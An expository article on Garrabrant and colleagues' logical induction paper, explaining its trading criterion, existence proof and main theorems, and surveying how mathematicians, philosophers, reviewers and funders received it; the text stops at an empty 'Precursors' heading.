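# How mathematicians and philosophers received logical induction

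## What the logical induction paper proves

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and published it with four colleagues in September 2016. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) states one condition that such probabilities should meet, proves that a computer program can meet it, and derives from it many properties that earlier writers had asked for separately. Although MIRI works on the safety of artificial intelligence, the result belongs to logic and probability theory.

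Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that one's existing knowledge settles, but that one has not had the time or means to work out. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, which introduced the paper to readers of a mathematics blog, Yuan (2016) used the example of the digit of π in position 10¹⁰⁰. The digit has one definite value that a long enough computation would find, but nobody can run that computation in a reasonable time. Someone who thinks about the question will probably end up with a credence (a degree of belief from 0 to 1) of about 1/10 in each of the ten possible digits. A coin toss is different because no amount of thinking helps, and one has to look at the coin.

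Standard probability theory doesn't allow a credence of 1/10 that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, including certainty in every provable statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the basic laws: credences lie between 0 and 1, a tautology gets 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible statements is true equals the sum of the credences in each. It follows that if A implies B, the credence in B must be at least as high as the credence in A. If the digit is a 7, that fact is provable in arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, arithmetic disproves the claim and the credence must be 0.

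Coherence therefore requires logical omniscience, the idealisation that a reasoner is certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows from its beliefs. Yuan explains that a coherent set of credences that includes the axioms of arithmetic amounts to a probability distribution over the models of those axioms, the different structures in which they all hold. A provable sentence is true in every model, so a reasoner with such credences can doubt sentences that the axioms leave undecided, but not the value of a digit of π, which is provable.

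The usual defence of coherence, the Dutch book argument, goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable given someone's credences, that together guarantee that person a loss. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology gives an example. Someone has credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation, and so will pay 51 cents each for two tickets that pay $1, one if the statement is true and the other if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so the buyer spends $1.02 and receives $1.

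Ignorance of arithmetic exposes a person to the same kind of loss. Someone with credence 1/10 that a certain digit is a 7 will sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. A bookie who has computed the digit and found a 7 can buy the ticket and be certain of a 90-cent profit. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the other party doesn't. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking had raised a related problem, which he credited to the statistician Leonard Savage. A person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking and others proposed relaxing the laws of probability until someone proves the implication in question. That leaves open what credence to hold before the proof arrives, including for a digit nobody can compute.

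### The criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea of a Dutch book but limit what the bookie can do. Time is divided into days, and a procedure called a deductive process lists more and more proved statements as the days pass. In the paper's standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of the language, as if "each sentence were a stock" (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). A share pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so the price is also the reasoner's credence in the sentence.

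"Logical Induction" replaces the bookies with traders. A trader is a polynomial-time strategy for buying and selling shares in statements, in amounts that vary continuously with the prices. Polynomial time means that the time needed to compute the orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The reasoner must accept every order at the posted price. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader with bounded possible losses can make unbounded profits by trading at the reasoner's prices. A logical inductor is a sequence of price assignments, read as credences, that meets this criterion.

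The formal version has to say what a share is worth before anyone has settled the sentence. A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. The prices are a computable sequence P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, where Pₙ gives each sentence φ a rational number Pₙ(φ) from 0 to 1. On day n the trader makes a trade of the form

Tₙ = ξ₁ · (φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ · (φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

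Each ξ is a continuous function of the prices up to and including day n. It gives the number of shares the trader buys, and a negative number means a sale. A world W assigns true (1) or false (0) to every sentence in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and W is still open on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true. W(Tₙ) is then the profit or loss on that day's trade if W is the real world. The trader exploits the prices if the set of values

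W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W still open on day n,

has a lower bound and no upper bound. The prices meet the criterion relative to the deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits them.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks at most 50 cents a day until day t, when the theorem appears on the list. After that, each new share costs 50 cents and is worth a dollar, so the trader's profit grows without bound.

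The paper's second example shows why the definition uses worlds instead of waiting for shares to pay out. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for five dollars in all. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least ten of the twenty shares pay in every world still open, so the trader is ahead by at least five dollars even though neither φ nor ψ will ever be proved. If the prices stay there, the trader can repeat the purchase and exploit them.

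### Why such prices exist

The main theorem is that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter conference version, states the theorem without the proof. The theorem looks doubtful because the prices must keep infinitely many traders from exploiting them, and must allow for orders that themselves depend on the prices.

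The proof first lists the traders, one for each pair of a computer program and a polynomial. On day n, the program runs for at most the number of steps the polynomial gives for n, and its output is that day's trade if it has the right form. Otherwise the trade is zero. Every polynomial-time trader is on this list.

For each trader and each whole number b, the proof next makes a copy of the trader with a budget of b dollars. It scales down or cancels the copy's trades so that the copy can never be more than b dollars behind in any open world. A trader that exploits the prices has bounded losses by definition, so some budget is large enough to leave its trades unchanged.

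The proof then combines all the copies into one "trading firm", in which the kth trader with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The kth trader joins only on day k, which helps keep each day's trade a finite, computable sum. The weights shrink fast enough that the combined losses never exceed two dollars. If any trader exploits the prices, the firm does too, because it earns a fixed fraction of that trader's unbounded profit, minus at most two dollars.

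It is therefore enough to find prices that the firm cannot exploit. On day n the firm's orders concern finitely many sentences and depend continuously on that day's prices. A rule can adjust any set of prices by adding to each one the number of shares of that sentence the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and then cutting the result off at 0 and 1. This rule is a continuous map from a cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, any sentence the firm buys must already be priced at 1, and any sentence it sells must be priced at 0. Such trades cannot make a profit, whether the sentence is true or false. A brute-force search finds rational prices close enough to these that the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Its total gain over all days is at most one dollar, so the firm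 does not exploit the prices, and neither does any trader on the list.

Oscar Cunningham, who sketched this argument in a comment under Yuan's post, explained the role of continuity with a bet that changes direction at 60%. In a numerical version, one trader buys (0.6 − p)/0.05 shares of a sentence at price p, capped at one share bought or sold. Another buys one share at any price below 0.6 and sells one at 0.6 or above. Buying makes a profit if the sentence is true, and selling makes a profit if it is false. The table gives each trader's best-case profit in dollars.

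| Price | Continuous trader | Best-case profit | Discontinuous trader | Best-case profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | buys 1 | 0.45 | buys 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.58 | buys 0.4 | 0.168 | buys 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 | no trade | 0 | sells 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.62 | sells 0.4 | 0.248 | sells 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.65 | sells 1 | 0.65 | sells 1 | 0.65 |

The price 0.6 is safe against the first trader, and it is the only price that the adjustment rule leaves unchanged. At 0.58, for example, the rule adds 0.4 and moves the price to 0.98. With the second trader, the rule moves every price below 0.6 to 1 and every other price to 0, so it has no fixed point. At every price, there is a world in which the second trader gains more than 40 cents.

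A standard device of logic yields, for each day n, a sentence that amounts to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.6" (the paper's version uses 50 cents). The discontinuous trader buys the sentence if the price is below 0.6, which makes the sentence true, and sells it if the price is 0.6 or more, which makes it false, so the trader gains in both cases. One such gain is not yet exploitation, but by making one bet at a time and waiting for the deductive process to settle it, the trader would profit without limit and never have more than a dollar at risk. No prices could meet a criterion that admitted this trader.

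### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen requirements that researchers had proposed, or might propose, for good reasoning under logical uncertainty. They designed their criterion to satisfy two of them, computability and resistance to Dutch books in practice, and proved that ten more follow from it. At least one of the other five was unattainable. Haim Gaifman had proposed in 1964 that credence in a universal claim should approach 1 as the reasoner checks more and more of its instances, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computable method can do this while meeting certain other requirements on the list.

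Each proof shows that if the prices lacked the property in question, some trader could exploit them. The proofs all assume a consistent background theory, such as Peano arithmetic, and a deductive process that eventually rules out every world inconsistent with it. The four results below describe what happens as n grows, but not how soon it happens.

Provability induction is the result that if a polynomial-time program can write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, then Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth theorem on day n, tends to 1. For a sequence of refutable sentences generated the same way, the price tends to 0. The proofs may be arbitrarily long. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once. The claim for each single input is easy to state and can be proved by running the program. For large n, the price of the nth claim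 is therefore close to 1 by day n, however many days the run would take. Otherwise, a trader could repeatedly buy a share when the price fell below 1 − ε, wait for the proof and gain at least ε. *Logical Induction* compares this to G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

The digits of π need a different theorem, because "this digit is a 7" is sometimes true and sometimes false. The theorem again concerns a sequence that a polynomial-time program can write down, but here the theory proves some of the sentences and refutes the rest. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the long-run share of true sentences remains p under every efficient rule for selecting or weighting infinitely many of them, including rules that use the market's prices. In that case, Pₙ(φₙ) tends to p. The paper's example uses the digit in position Ack(n,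 n), where Ack is the extremely fast-growing Ackermann function, because a polynomial-time trader can compute the plain nth digit by day n. If the Ackermann digits are pseudorandom in this sense, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 0.1 while the digit itself is still too hard to compute.

That "if" matters because whether π is normal in base 10, which would at least make every digit equally common in the long run, was a wide open problem when Yuan wrote. The theorem also applies to a sequence, so it doesn't fix the credence for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit on any particular day. Still, the combination with provability induction was new. According to MIRI's announcement post, *New paper*, the group had simple algorithms for recognising patterns in what is provable and others for recognising statistical patterns, but the two kinds seemed incompatible, and Garrabrant found logical inductors while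 looking for a way to do both.

Prices cannot be required to be coherent from the start, but they become coherent in the limit. The price of every sentence converges, because if it kept swinging between a low and a high value, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for every theorem, 0 for every refutable sentence, and strictly between the two for every sentence the theory leaves undecided. Taken alone, this is the least surprising of the four results. Demski's 2012 algorithm is also coherent in the limit, and even a crude program that gives every sentence 0 until it finds a proof will end with 1 on exactly the theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge both points and say the appeal of their method is how early the prices become reasonable.

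The last result is about credences in statements about credences. It requires a background theory that can represent computable functions, so that a sentence can mention the prices. Let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be a sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can generate, and let aₙ and bₙ be bounds that an efficient rule can compute from the prices. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ and bₙ by a small margin, then the price on day n of the sentence "Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ and bₙ" is close to 1. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside those bounds by that margin, the price is close to 0. Both the margin and the price's distance from 1 or 0 shrink to zero as n grows.

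The theorem exempts prices right at a bound, which is where the prices of self-referential sentences end up. This happens with the earlier sentences of the form "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.6". If the price were well under 0.6, the sentence would be true and worth buying, and if it were well over 0.6, the sentence would be false and worth selling. The authors prove that the prices of these sentences converge to 0.6, so closely that no polynomial-time trader can predict which side the next one will fall on well enough to profit.

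## The discussion on mathematics blogs in 2016

Two well-known blogs discussed the paper within a month of its release on 12 September 2016. Yuan's introduction appeared on 19 September at The n-Category Café, a group blog read by mathematicians, physicists and philosophers, and drew 25 comments. Yuan was "excited about this circle of ideas" and hoped mathematicians would give it more attention.

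Yuan also suggested, "very speculatively", that logical induction might shed light on mathematicians' informal probabilistic arguments for and against conjectures. Yuan's example was an argument by Kent Boklan and John Conway that there are no Fermat primes beyond the known ones. A Fermat number has the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1. The first five, for n = 0 to 4, are prime, and mathematicians had shown that those for n = 5 to 32 are not. A number near N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, or about 1/(2ⁿ ln 2) for the nth Fermat number. Adding up these probabilities from n = 33 onwards gives about 3 in 10 billion, so a sixth Fermat prime is very unlikely even by this crude version of the argument.

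Nothing about a Fermat number is random, however, so it is unclear what the 3 in 10 billion measures. A theory of credences under logical uncertainty should help explain that, but the 2016 theorems are about sequences, and "there is no sixth Fermat prime" is a single sentence. This difference between sequences and single conjectures comes up throughout the argument that followed in the comments.

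### Corfield's objection

David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, objected the next morning that the paper had little to offer on the question that most interested him, which was where a mathematician's reasoned belief in a conjecture comes from. He did not oppose the project, and his book *Towards a Philosophy of Real Mathematics* has a chapter defending Bayesianism about mathematics, the view that mathematicians hold degrees of belief in conjectures and revise them by the laws of probability. He recalled that this idea had met a good deal of scepticism in 2003.

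Corfield's own answer, taken from the mathematician George Pólya, was that it comes largely from analogy. One of Pólya's rules is that if A is analogous to B, and A turns out to be true, B becomes more likely. Pólya explained the rule by supposing an unknown "common ground", H, that implies both A and B. Whether it is reasonable to expect such an H depends on the mathematician's experience.

Leonhard Euler's sum of the reciprocals of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, was one of Pólya's examples. The function sin x / x is zero at ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on. A polynomial with those zeros, and with the value 1 at x = 0, would be a product of factors (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)… . Euler treated sin x / x as if it were such a polynomial, although it has infinitely many zeros. Multiplying out the product gives −(1/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) as the coefficient of x². In the power series for sin x / x, that coefficient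 is −1/6, so the sum must be π²/6. This is correct, but the theorem that justifies the step, the Weierstrass factorisation theorem, belongs to a framework that Euler didn't have. Corfield wanted to know what about the resemblance made Euler trust it.

He also quoted the topologist John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, which is now a theorem. According to Morgan, experts had no consensus on it until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture, the Geometrization Conjecture. Thurston's evidence for the broader conjecture had no direct bearing on Poincaré's, yet experts came to believe both. Morgan called this paradoxical. Corfield disagreed, and the laws of probability support him. The Geometrization Conjecture implies the Poincaré conjecture, so anyone 90% confident in the first must be at least 90% confident in the second.

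Corfield's most detailed example concerned the problem of old evidence, a well-known difficulty for Bayesian accounts of science. Suppose a scientist is already certain of an observation e, devises a theory T, and then discovers that T accounts for e. Bayes' theorem gives

P(T | e) = P(e | T) · P(T) / P(e) = 1 · P(T) / 1 = P(T),

so the discovery should leave the scientist's credence in T where it was. In practice scientists are encouraged when a theory explains something they already knew. Corfield mentioned the perihelion of Mercury, a drift in the planet's orbit that astronomers had measured decades before general relativity explained it.

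In his mathematical version, someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a frustum, a cone with its tip cut off, using its height h and the radii r and R of its two circular ends. The formula gives the right area for a cylinder, when R = r, and the person is now 50% sure of it. A friend then points out that it also gives the right area when h = 0, which flattens the frustum into an annulus (a flat ring). The person becomes more confident, despite having known the area of an annulus for years. The correct formula, π(R + r)√(h² + (R − r)²), reduces to 2πrh in the first case and to π(R² − r²) in the second.

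Let F be "the formula is correct" and A be "the formula gives the right result for the annulus". If F is true, A is certain. Corfield put the credence that the formula is wrong but still passes the check at 0.1. Then P(A) = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and

P(F | A) = P(A | F) · P(F) / P(A) = 0.5 / 0.6,

or about 83%. Most of the work is done by the 0.1. If wrong formulas nearly always passed, so that the figure was 0.4, the check would raise the credence only to about 56%. With 0.01 it would rise to 98%. Corfield made the same point about science later in the thread: one needs a sense of how easily rival theories could account for the evidence.

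The calculation works because the new information is A, which the person wasn't sure of beforehand. A coherent reasoner could never be unsure of A, since mathematics settles both A and F. Mike Shulman, a mathematician, wrote that the consensus seemed to be that the problem of old evidence comes from logical omniscience, and Yuan agreed. Corfield's example is therefore a good reason to want a theory that drops omniscience, as logical induction does.

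Corfield objected to what the theory provides. Garrabrant and colleagues had written that a good account should, among other things, handle old evidence and that an algorithm should "be able to target specific, decision-relevant claims" as efficiently as its resources allow. Corfield quoted the second item and concluded from their discussion of it that "we are to expect very little on this front".

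### Whether a logical inductor can detect analogies

Shulman didn't at first see how directing thought was relevant to Corfield's question about belief. As he understood it, nobody can tell the logical induction algorithm to look for evidence about a particular statement X. If no algorithm could be directed in this way, he wrote, truth in mathematics would be "nonlocal", with no way to tell in advance whether two statements are logically related. He thought that would be very interesting, given how often distant fields of mathematics turn out to overlap. Corfield replied that it depends on the language. Statements might well look scattered in untyped first-order logic, the plain formal language of most logic textbooks, but a better-chosen language would have more of a chance of avoiding this. The analogies that interested him and Pólya were professionals' hunches, usually formed before any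 overarching theory exists.

Shulman then asked whether this algorithm, or any other, could detect analogies, adding that he hadn't read how it worked. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, answered that in a certain sense a logical inductor detects every analogy that a polynomial-time method can detect. Suppose an efficient program generates two sequences of sentences, φ₁, φ₂, … about one kind of mathematical object and ψ₁, ψ₂, … about another. The sentences are hard to decide, but φₙ and ψₙ are usually both true or both false. Then the price of φₙ on day n will come close to the price of ψₙ. The two prices will stay apart only where the difference helps predict φₙ better than copying the price of ψₙ would.

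Shulman found this interesting, "at least philosophically", but doubted that many real analogies take the form of two efficiently listed sequences that match one for one. Benson-Tilsen agreed and offered a broader argument. If human mathematicians have some procedure for making creative leaps that repeatedly produces accurate judgements before anyone has a proof, then presumably some polynomial-time trader could use the same procedure to bet. The inductor's prices would then have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' predictions.

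Euler's sum shows that this argument covers hunches that no theory yet justifies, provided they come in long series and can be checked. A trader wouldn't need the Weierstrass theorem, or any other account of the common ground. It could apply Euler's trick to one function after another, bet that the result agrees with a direct numerical calculation, and collect its winnings when the calculation finished. Some bets would lose, because a function's zeros alone don't fix the coefficients of its power series. For example, eˣ · sin x / x has the same zeros as sin x / x but a different power series. If an efficient rule could pick out the functions for which the trick works, a trader using that rule would make money from any prices that didn't reflect it, so a logical inductor's prices would eventually have to.

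Euler was judging a single sum, though, and the guarantee doesn't apply to single cases. Anyone could overwrite a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers and it would still be a logical inductor, since no trader can make an unlimited profit in a million days. Likewise, the criterion doesn't require a credence of 83% in Corfield's frustum formula after the check, but it can support a claim about an endless sequence of such formulas. If five in six of those that pass the check are correct, and no efficient rule can pick out the incorrect ones, the price of "this formula is correct" tends towards 5/6 for the formulas that pass.

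In slides that autumn on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues, Andrew Critch, another of the authors, noted that a reasoner seemed to need good calibration only on bets settled "sufficiently quickly", though he added that the question was still under research. (Good calibration means, for example, that about 70% of the statements priced at 70% turn out true.) Mathematicians rely on analogy most for conjectures that stay open for decades, so this is an awkward limit for an answer to Corfield.

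Benson-Tilsen's broader argument has a different weakness. He assumes, with the word "presumably", that a polynomial-time program can reproduce whatever mathematicians do when they make a leap. Even if that is right, the argument shows only that a logical inductor will match any efficient method that works. It doesn't show which methods work, or why Euler was justified in trusting the resemblance between a power series and a polynomial. Benson-Tilsen gave a fair answer to Shulman's question of whether the algorithm can detect analogies, but made little progress on Corfield's question of what makes belief in a conjecture reasonable.

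Yuan wrote that Corfield's question, how human mathematicians in fact use analogy, probably has more to do with cognitive science than with formal theories of logical uncertainty. Yuan saw the paper as closer to a study of how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason. Once both questions have answers, one can compare people's reasoning with the ideal, as one already can for ordinary uncertainty, where Bayesian probability is the standard.

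This is a reasonable account of what the paper was for, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Corfield had asked about a *reasoned* degree of belief. Pólya's rule about analogous statements is advice on how confident to be, and the 83% in the frustum example is how confident the person should be after the check. An ideal mathematician with limited time would also need to know which resemblances to take seriously and which conjecture to think about next. Nate Soares, a third author, nearly conceded the last point a week later, when he wrote that one of the questions that interested him was how a reasoner should choose which computations to run to avoid wasting time.

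### Tao and Baez

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, left one comment, on 21 September. He wrote that the computer scientist Boaz Barak had proposed modelling logical uncertainty with a "Bayesian" flavour of complexity theory, and linked to Barak's post from October 2015. The core notion of Barak's proposal is a "Bayesian pseudo-distribution". Tao added that the approach didn't yet have much of a rigorous framework, and that the "frequentist" side of complexity theory was far better developed.

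The two flavours differ in where the probabilities come from. In the frequentist kind, a process produces random outputs, and the question is whether an efficient test can distinguish them from the outputs of some other process. In Barak's kind, the object is fixed, like a digit of π, and the probabilities describe what an observer with limited computing power can work out about it. Garrabrant and his colleagues were working on the same problem but took a different approach. Tao's remark about the missing framework was about Barak's proposal. He didn't mention the logical induction criterion or its theorems, so the remark is neither praise nor criticism of them.

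John Baez, a mathematical physicist and one of the blog's founders, wrote on 26 September that he had nothing to contribute "except a buzzphrase: bounded rationality". The phrase comes from economics, where it refers to models in which reasoning takes decision-makers time and effort. Baez suspected the idea would matter for a theory of probability for mathematical statements, and in turn for developing AI that can do mathematics. He suggested reading the economists' work, and thought they might need help from mathematicians.

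He said nothing about the theorem either. Soares replied that he was "pretty hopeful" the work would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality, and asked Baez which directions he would be excited to see. Besides the choice of computations, Soares listed game theory for players with limited reasoning ability, and the puzzle of how to reason about what would have happened if a program had output "cooperate" when it is logically impossible for it to output anything but "defect". Soares's comment was the last in the thread, so Baez didn't answer his question there.

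### Aaronson's post and the Penn seminar

On 9 October, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote one paragraph about the paper in a news round-up on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized (Aaronson 2016, *Archive for October, 2016*). He called it a "major 130-page paper", summarised its method as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures", and said he couldn't do the work justice in a paragraph. He hoped that "this sophisticated paper gets the attention it deserves" from mathematicians, logicians, computer scientists, economists and others.

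Aaronson also wrote that the paper took on a question his readers kept raising. At the start of September, Aaronson (2016), in *Shtetl-Optimized Open Thread*, invited readers to put questions to one another. On 3 September, nine days before the paper appeared, one of them raised it by asking what "probably" means when complexity theorists call an unproved conjecture probably true. Another reader answered that he disliked any framework that reduces what we know about a statement to a single number, an objection that would apply to logical induction as much as to ordinary Bayesian probability.

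Aaronson wrote warmly about logical induction, but not about everything in the round-up. A few lines later, he wrote that a paper on deep learning by Henry Lin and Max Tegmark seemed to him to contain a lot of standard insights in different language, and that one of its claims confused him. He summarized and recommended the work on logical induction, but didn't compare the result with earlier work or single out a theorem as new or difficult.

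On 28 November, Critch (2016) presented the paper at the University of Pennsylvania's Logic and Computation Seminar, calling the criterion "Garrabrant induction". His abstract described the algorithm as a candidate model of good reasoning with limited computing resources. The invitation shows that the seminar's organisers had some interest in the result, but the talk is not evidence of what other logicians thought of it, because Critch was one of the paper's authors.

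### The complaint about independence

MIRI (2016) listed both blog discussions in its October newsletter, and MIRI mentioned them again in a fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. A commenter there welcomed the "buzz around logical induction" but objected that the bloggers were people "already in MIRI's sphere of influence/former staff". The commenter did not name anyone or give details.

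The charge fits Aaronson only in part. He was a university professor, at MIT until that summer and then in Texas, not "former staff". He did have friends in MIRI's circle. In an after-dinner talk to quantum cryptographers, published in *Archive for September, 2016*, Aaronson (2016) mentioned having "a lot of friends in the Singularity / Friendly AI movement". He also described his work on quantum money with Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI researchers on logic and probability. Yuan mentions no connection with MIRI in his post, and the commenter gave no evidence of one.

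Whatever their ties, Yuan and Aaronson were the only people outside the author team who expressed enthusiasm in these posts. Corfield objected, Shulman was interested but doubtful, and Tao and Baez wrote about related ideas. The complaint therefore applies to all the outside praise. But it matters less than it might seem, because neither blogger reported checking the proofs and both were mainly asking other people to read the paper.

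## Publication, expert review and later technical work

Garrabrant and his co-authors posted the paper to arXiv, a preprint server, in September 2016 and last revised it there in December 2020. On 21 September 2016, they also posted it to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity (ECCC), an archive where complexity theorists circulate new results, as report TR16-154. The ECCC's board screens submissions, but neither archive referees proofs.

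A shorter version went through peer review. Garrabrant and colleagues published it as "A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience" in the TARK 2017 proceedings (EPTCS volume 251, pages 221–235). TARK (Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge) is a biennial conference for computer scientists, economists, logicians and philosophers who study formal models of knowledge, belief and choice. Logical omniscience is an old problem in that field, so the conference's referees were well placed to judge whether the criterion was a sensible answer to it.

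The fifteen-page version keeps the criterion, the statement that logical inductors exist, and the results on provability, self-reference and trust in one's own future beliefs. It leaves out the algorithm and all the proofs except two short sketches. It also omits the theorem on pseudorandom sequences, so the digits of π appear only in examples. The long paper gives seventeen requirements for good reasoning. The short one lists the twelve that logical inductors meet, drops Gaifman's requirement, which they cannot meet, and presents the other four at the end as drawbacks or open questions.

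The new title and framing suited the audience. Garrabrant and colleagues now compared their work with epistemic logic, which uses special symbols for "knows" and "believes", whereas they wrote statements about a reasoner's beliefs as ordinary sentences about what a program outputs. They also admitted that the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and that a more principled account might be possible.

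Acceptance at TARK shows that specialists found the criterion and its consequences worth presenting, but not that they checked the existence proof, because the submission referred readers to the long paper for it. MIRI said in 2016 that it was submitting the work to journals, but no journal version seems to have appeared. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (November 2026) still cites the preprint.

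### Expert reviews

The strongest expert endorsement is known publicly only through a funder's description. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, after recommending $500,000 in 2016. One of its two main reasons was a "very positive review" of the logical induction work by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy didn't name the reviewer, but said that the reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one of its close advisers and by the machine learning community generally.

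The review is evidence of quality, since Open Philanthropy had struggled to assess MIRI's technical work and the review significantly changed its view. But it is one opinion, from someone who already cared about MIRI's field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research, and it was still sceptical of the research's value because of what most of its advisers thought. Open Philanthropy also didn't report what the reviewer thought of the theorems as mathematics.

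Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) are much less enthusiastic, but they concern papers that MIRI researchers wrote before logical induction. An outside reviewer called the paper on a proof-checking system that reasons about its own proofs "an important milestone". The other two, "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", were direct forerunners of logical induction.

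"Inductive Coherence" gave a computable method whose credences become coherent in the limit and respect some logical relationships along the way. One outside reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but not particularly interesting. The reviewer saw no reason to single out those properties and noted that the running time was doubly exponential, roughly 2^(2ⁿ). A user also could not tell how close an early estimate was to its final value. The other outside reviewer wanted natural examples where the method gave sensible credences and older methods didn't. That reviewer also pointed to work on proof complexity, an area related to the proposal by Barak that Tao mentioned on the n-Category Café.

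"Asymptotic Convergence" concerned a forecaster who predicts the results of longer and longer computations by choosing among experts. If the nth result arrives eⁿ steps late, only 13 have arrived by step 1,000,000, too few to identify the best expert. Garrabrant and his co-authors therefore assumed that one expert was already optimal, and claimed to prove that their forecaster would eventually do as well. One of the two outside reviewers found gaps in the main proof, but suspected they were fixable with considerable effort. The other thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two".

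Soares (2016) agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that neither forerunner was especially compelling alone. He was interested instead in the relationship between the two, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

Several of the objections don't apply to the combined result. Its proof doesn't use the argument with the gaps. The choice of properties is also less arbitrary, because ten of them follow from the two that the authors designed the criterion to satisfy. Soares offered a natural example involving the axioms of Peano arithmetic, which include infinitely many axioms of induction. A method that treats these as independent and gives each a credence of 0.9 will give the first k of them a joint credence of 0.9ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows. The method then gives no sensible answer about what follows if they are all true. Garrabrant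 and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's limiting prices give the axioms a positive joint credence, even when its deductive process doesn't supply them.

### Running time and long-run guarantees

The objections about computing time and long-run guarantees do carry over. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm, because the time depends on the order in which the program lists traders and candidate prices. The search for prices is impractical. Even if the program considered only 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, it would have 101²⁰ combinations to search, or about 10⁴⁰.

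Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for a practical algorithm. The existing ideal methods of induction are uncomputable, so a doubly exponential one is progress. A reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" had called it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises from a lack of it. Soares's reply is enough to defend an existence theorem, but the reviewer has a point about logical induction as a model of reasoners with limited resources.

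Some of the slowness is unavoidable, because no logical inductor can run in polynomial time. If a program could compute each day's prices in polynomial time, a trader could run it to learn the prices before placing an order. The trader would then win every bet on sentences of the form "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.6", just as the discontinuous trader does. The ban on discontinuous trading wouldn't help, because the trader would decide the order in advance without reacting to the posted price.

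The reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" also suspected that no algorithm could tell how close an estimate was to its limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a similar result for every logical inductor. Suppose a computable function f took a sentence φ and a margin ε, and gave a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ was a theorem. One could then run two searches side by side:

- The first looks for a proof of φ.
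- The second looks for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no algorithm can do for a theory like Peano arithmetic.

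The proof uses only the facts that the prices are computable and that they tend to 1 for theorems and to limits below 1 for all other sentences, so any rival method with those features has the same limitation. The proof doesn't rule out useful bounds for narrower classes of sentences, and Garrabrant and colleagues suggested studying the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence. In 2020, Critch and David Krueger noted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that the theory still gave no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner would need for various tasks, and no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner could do.

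### Precursors

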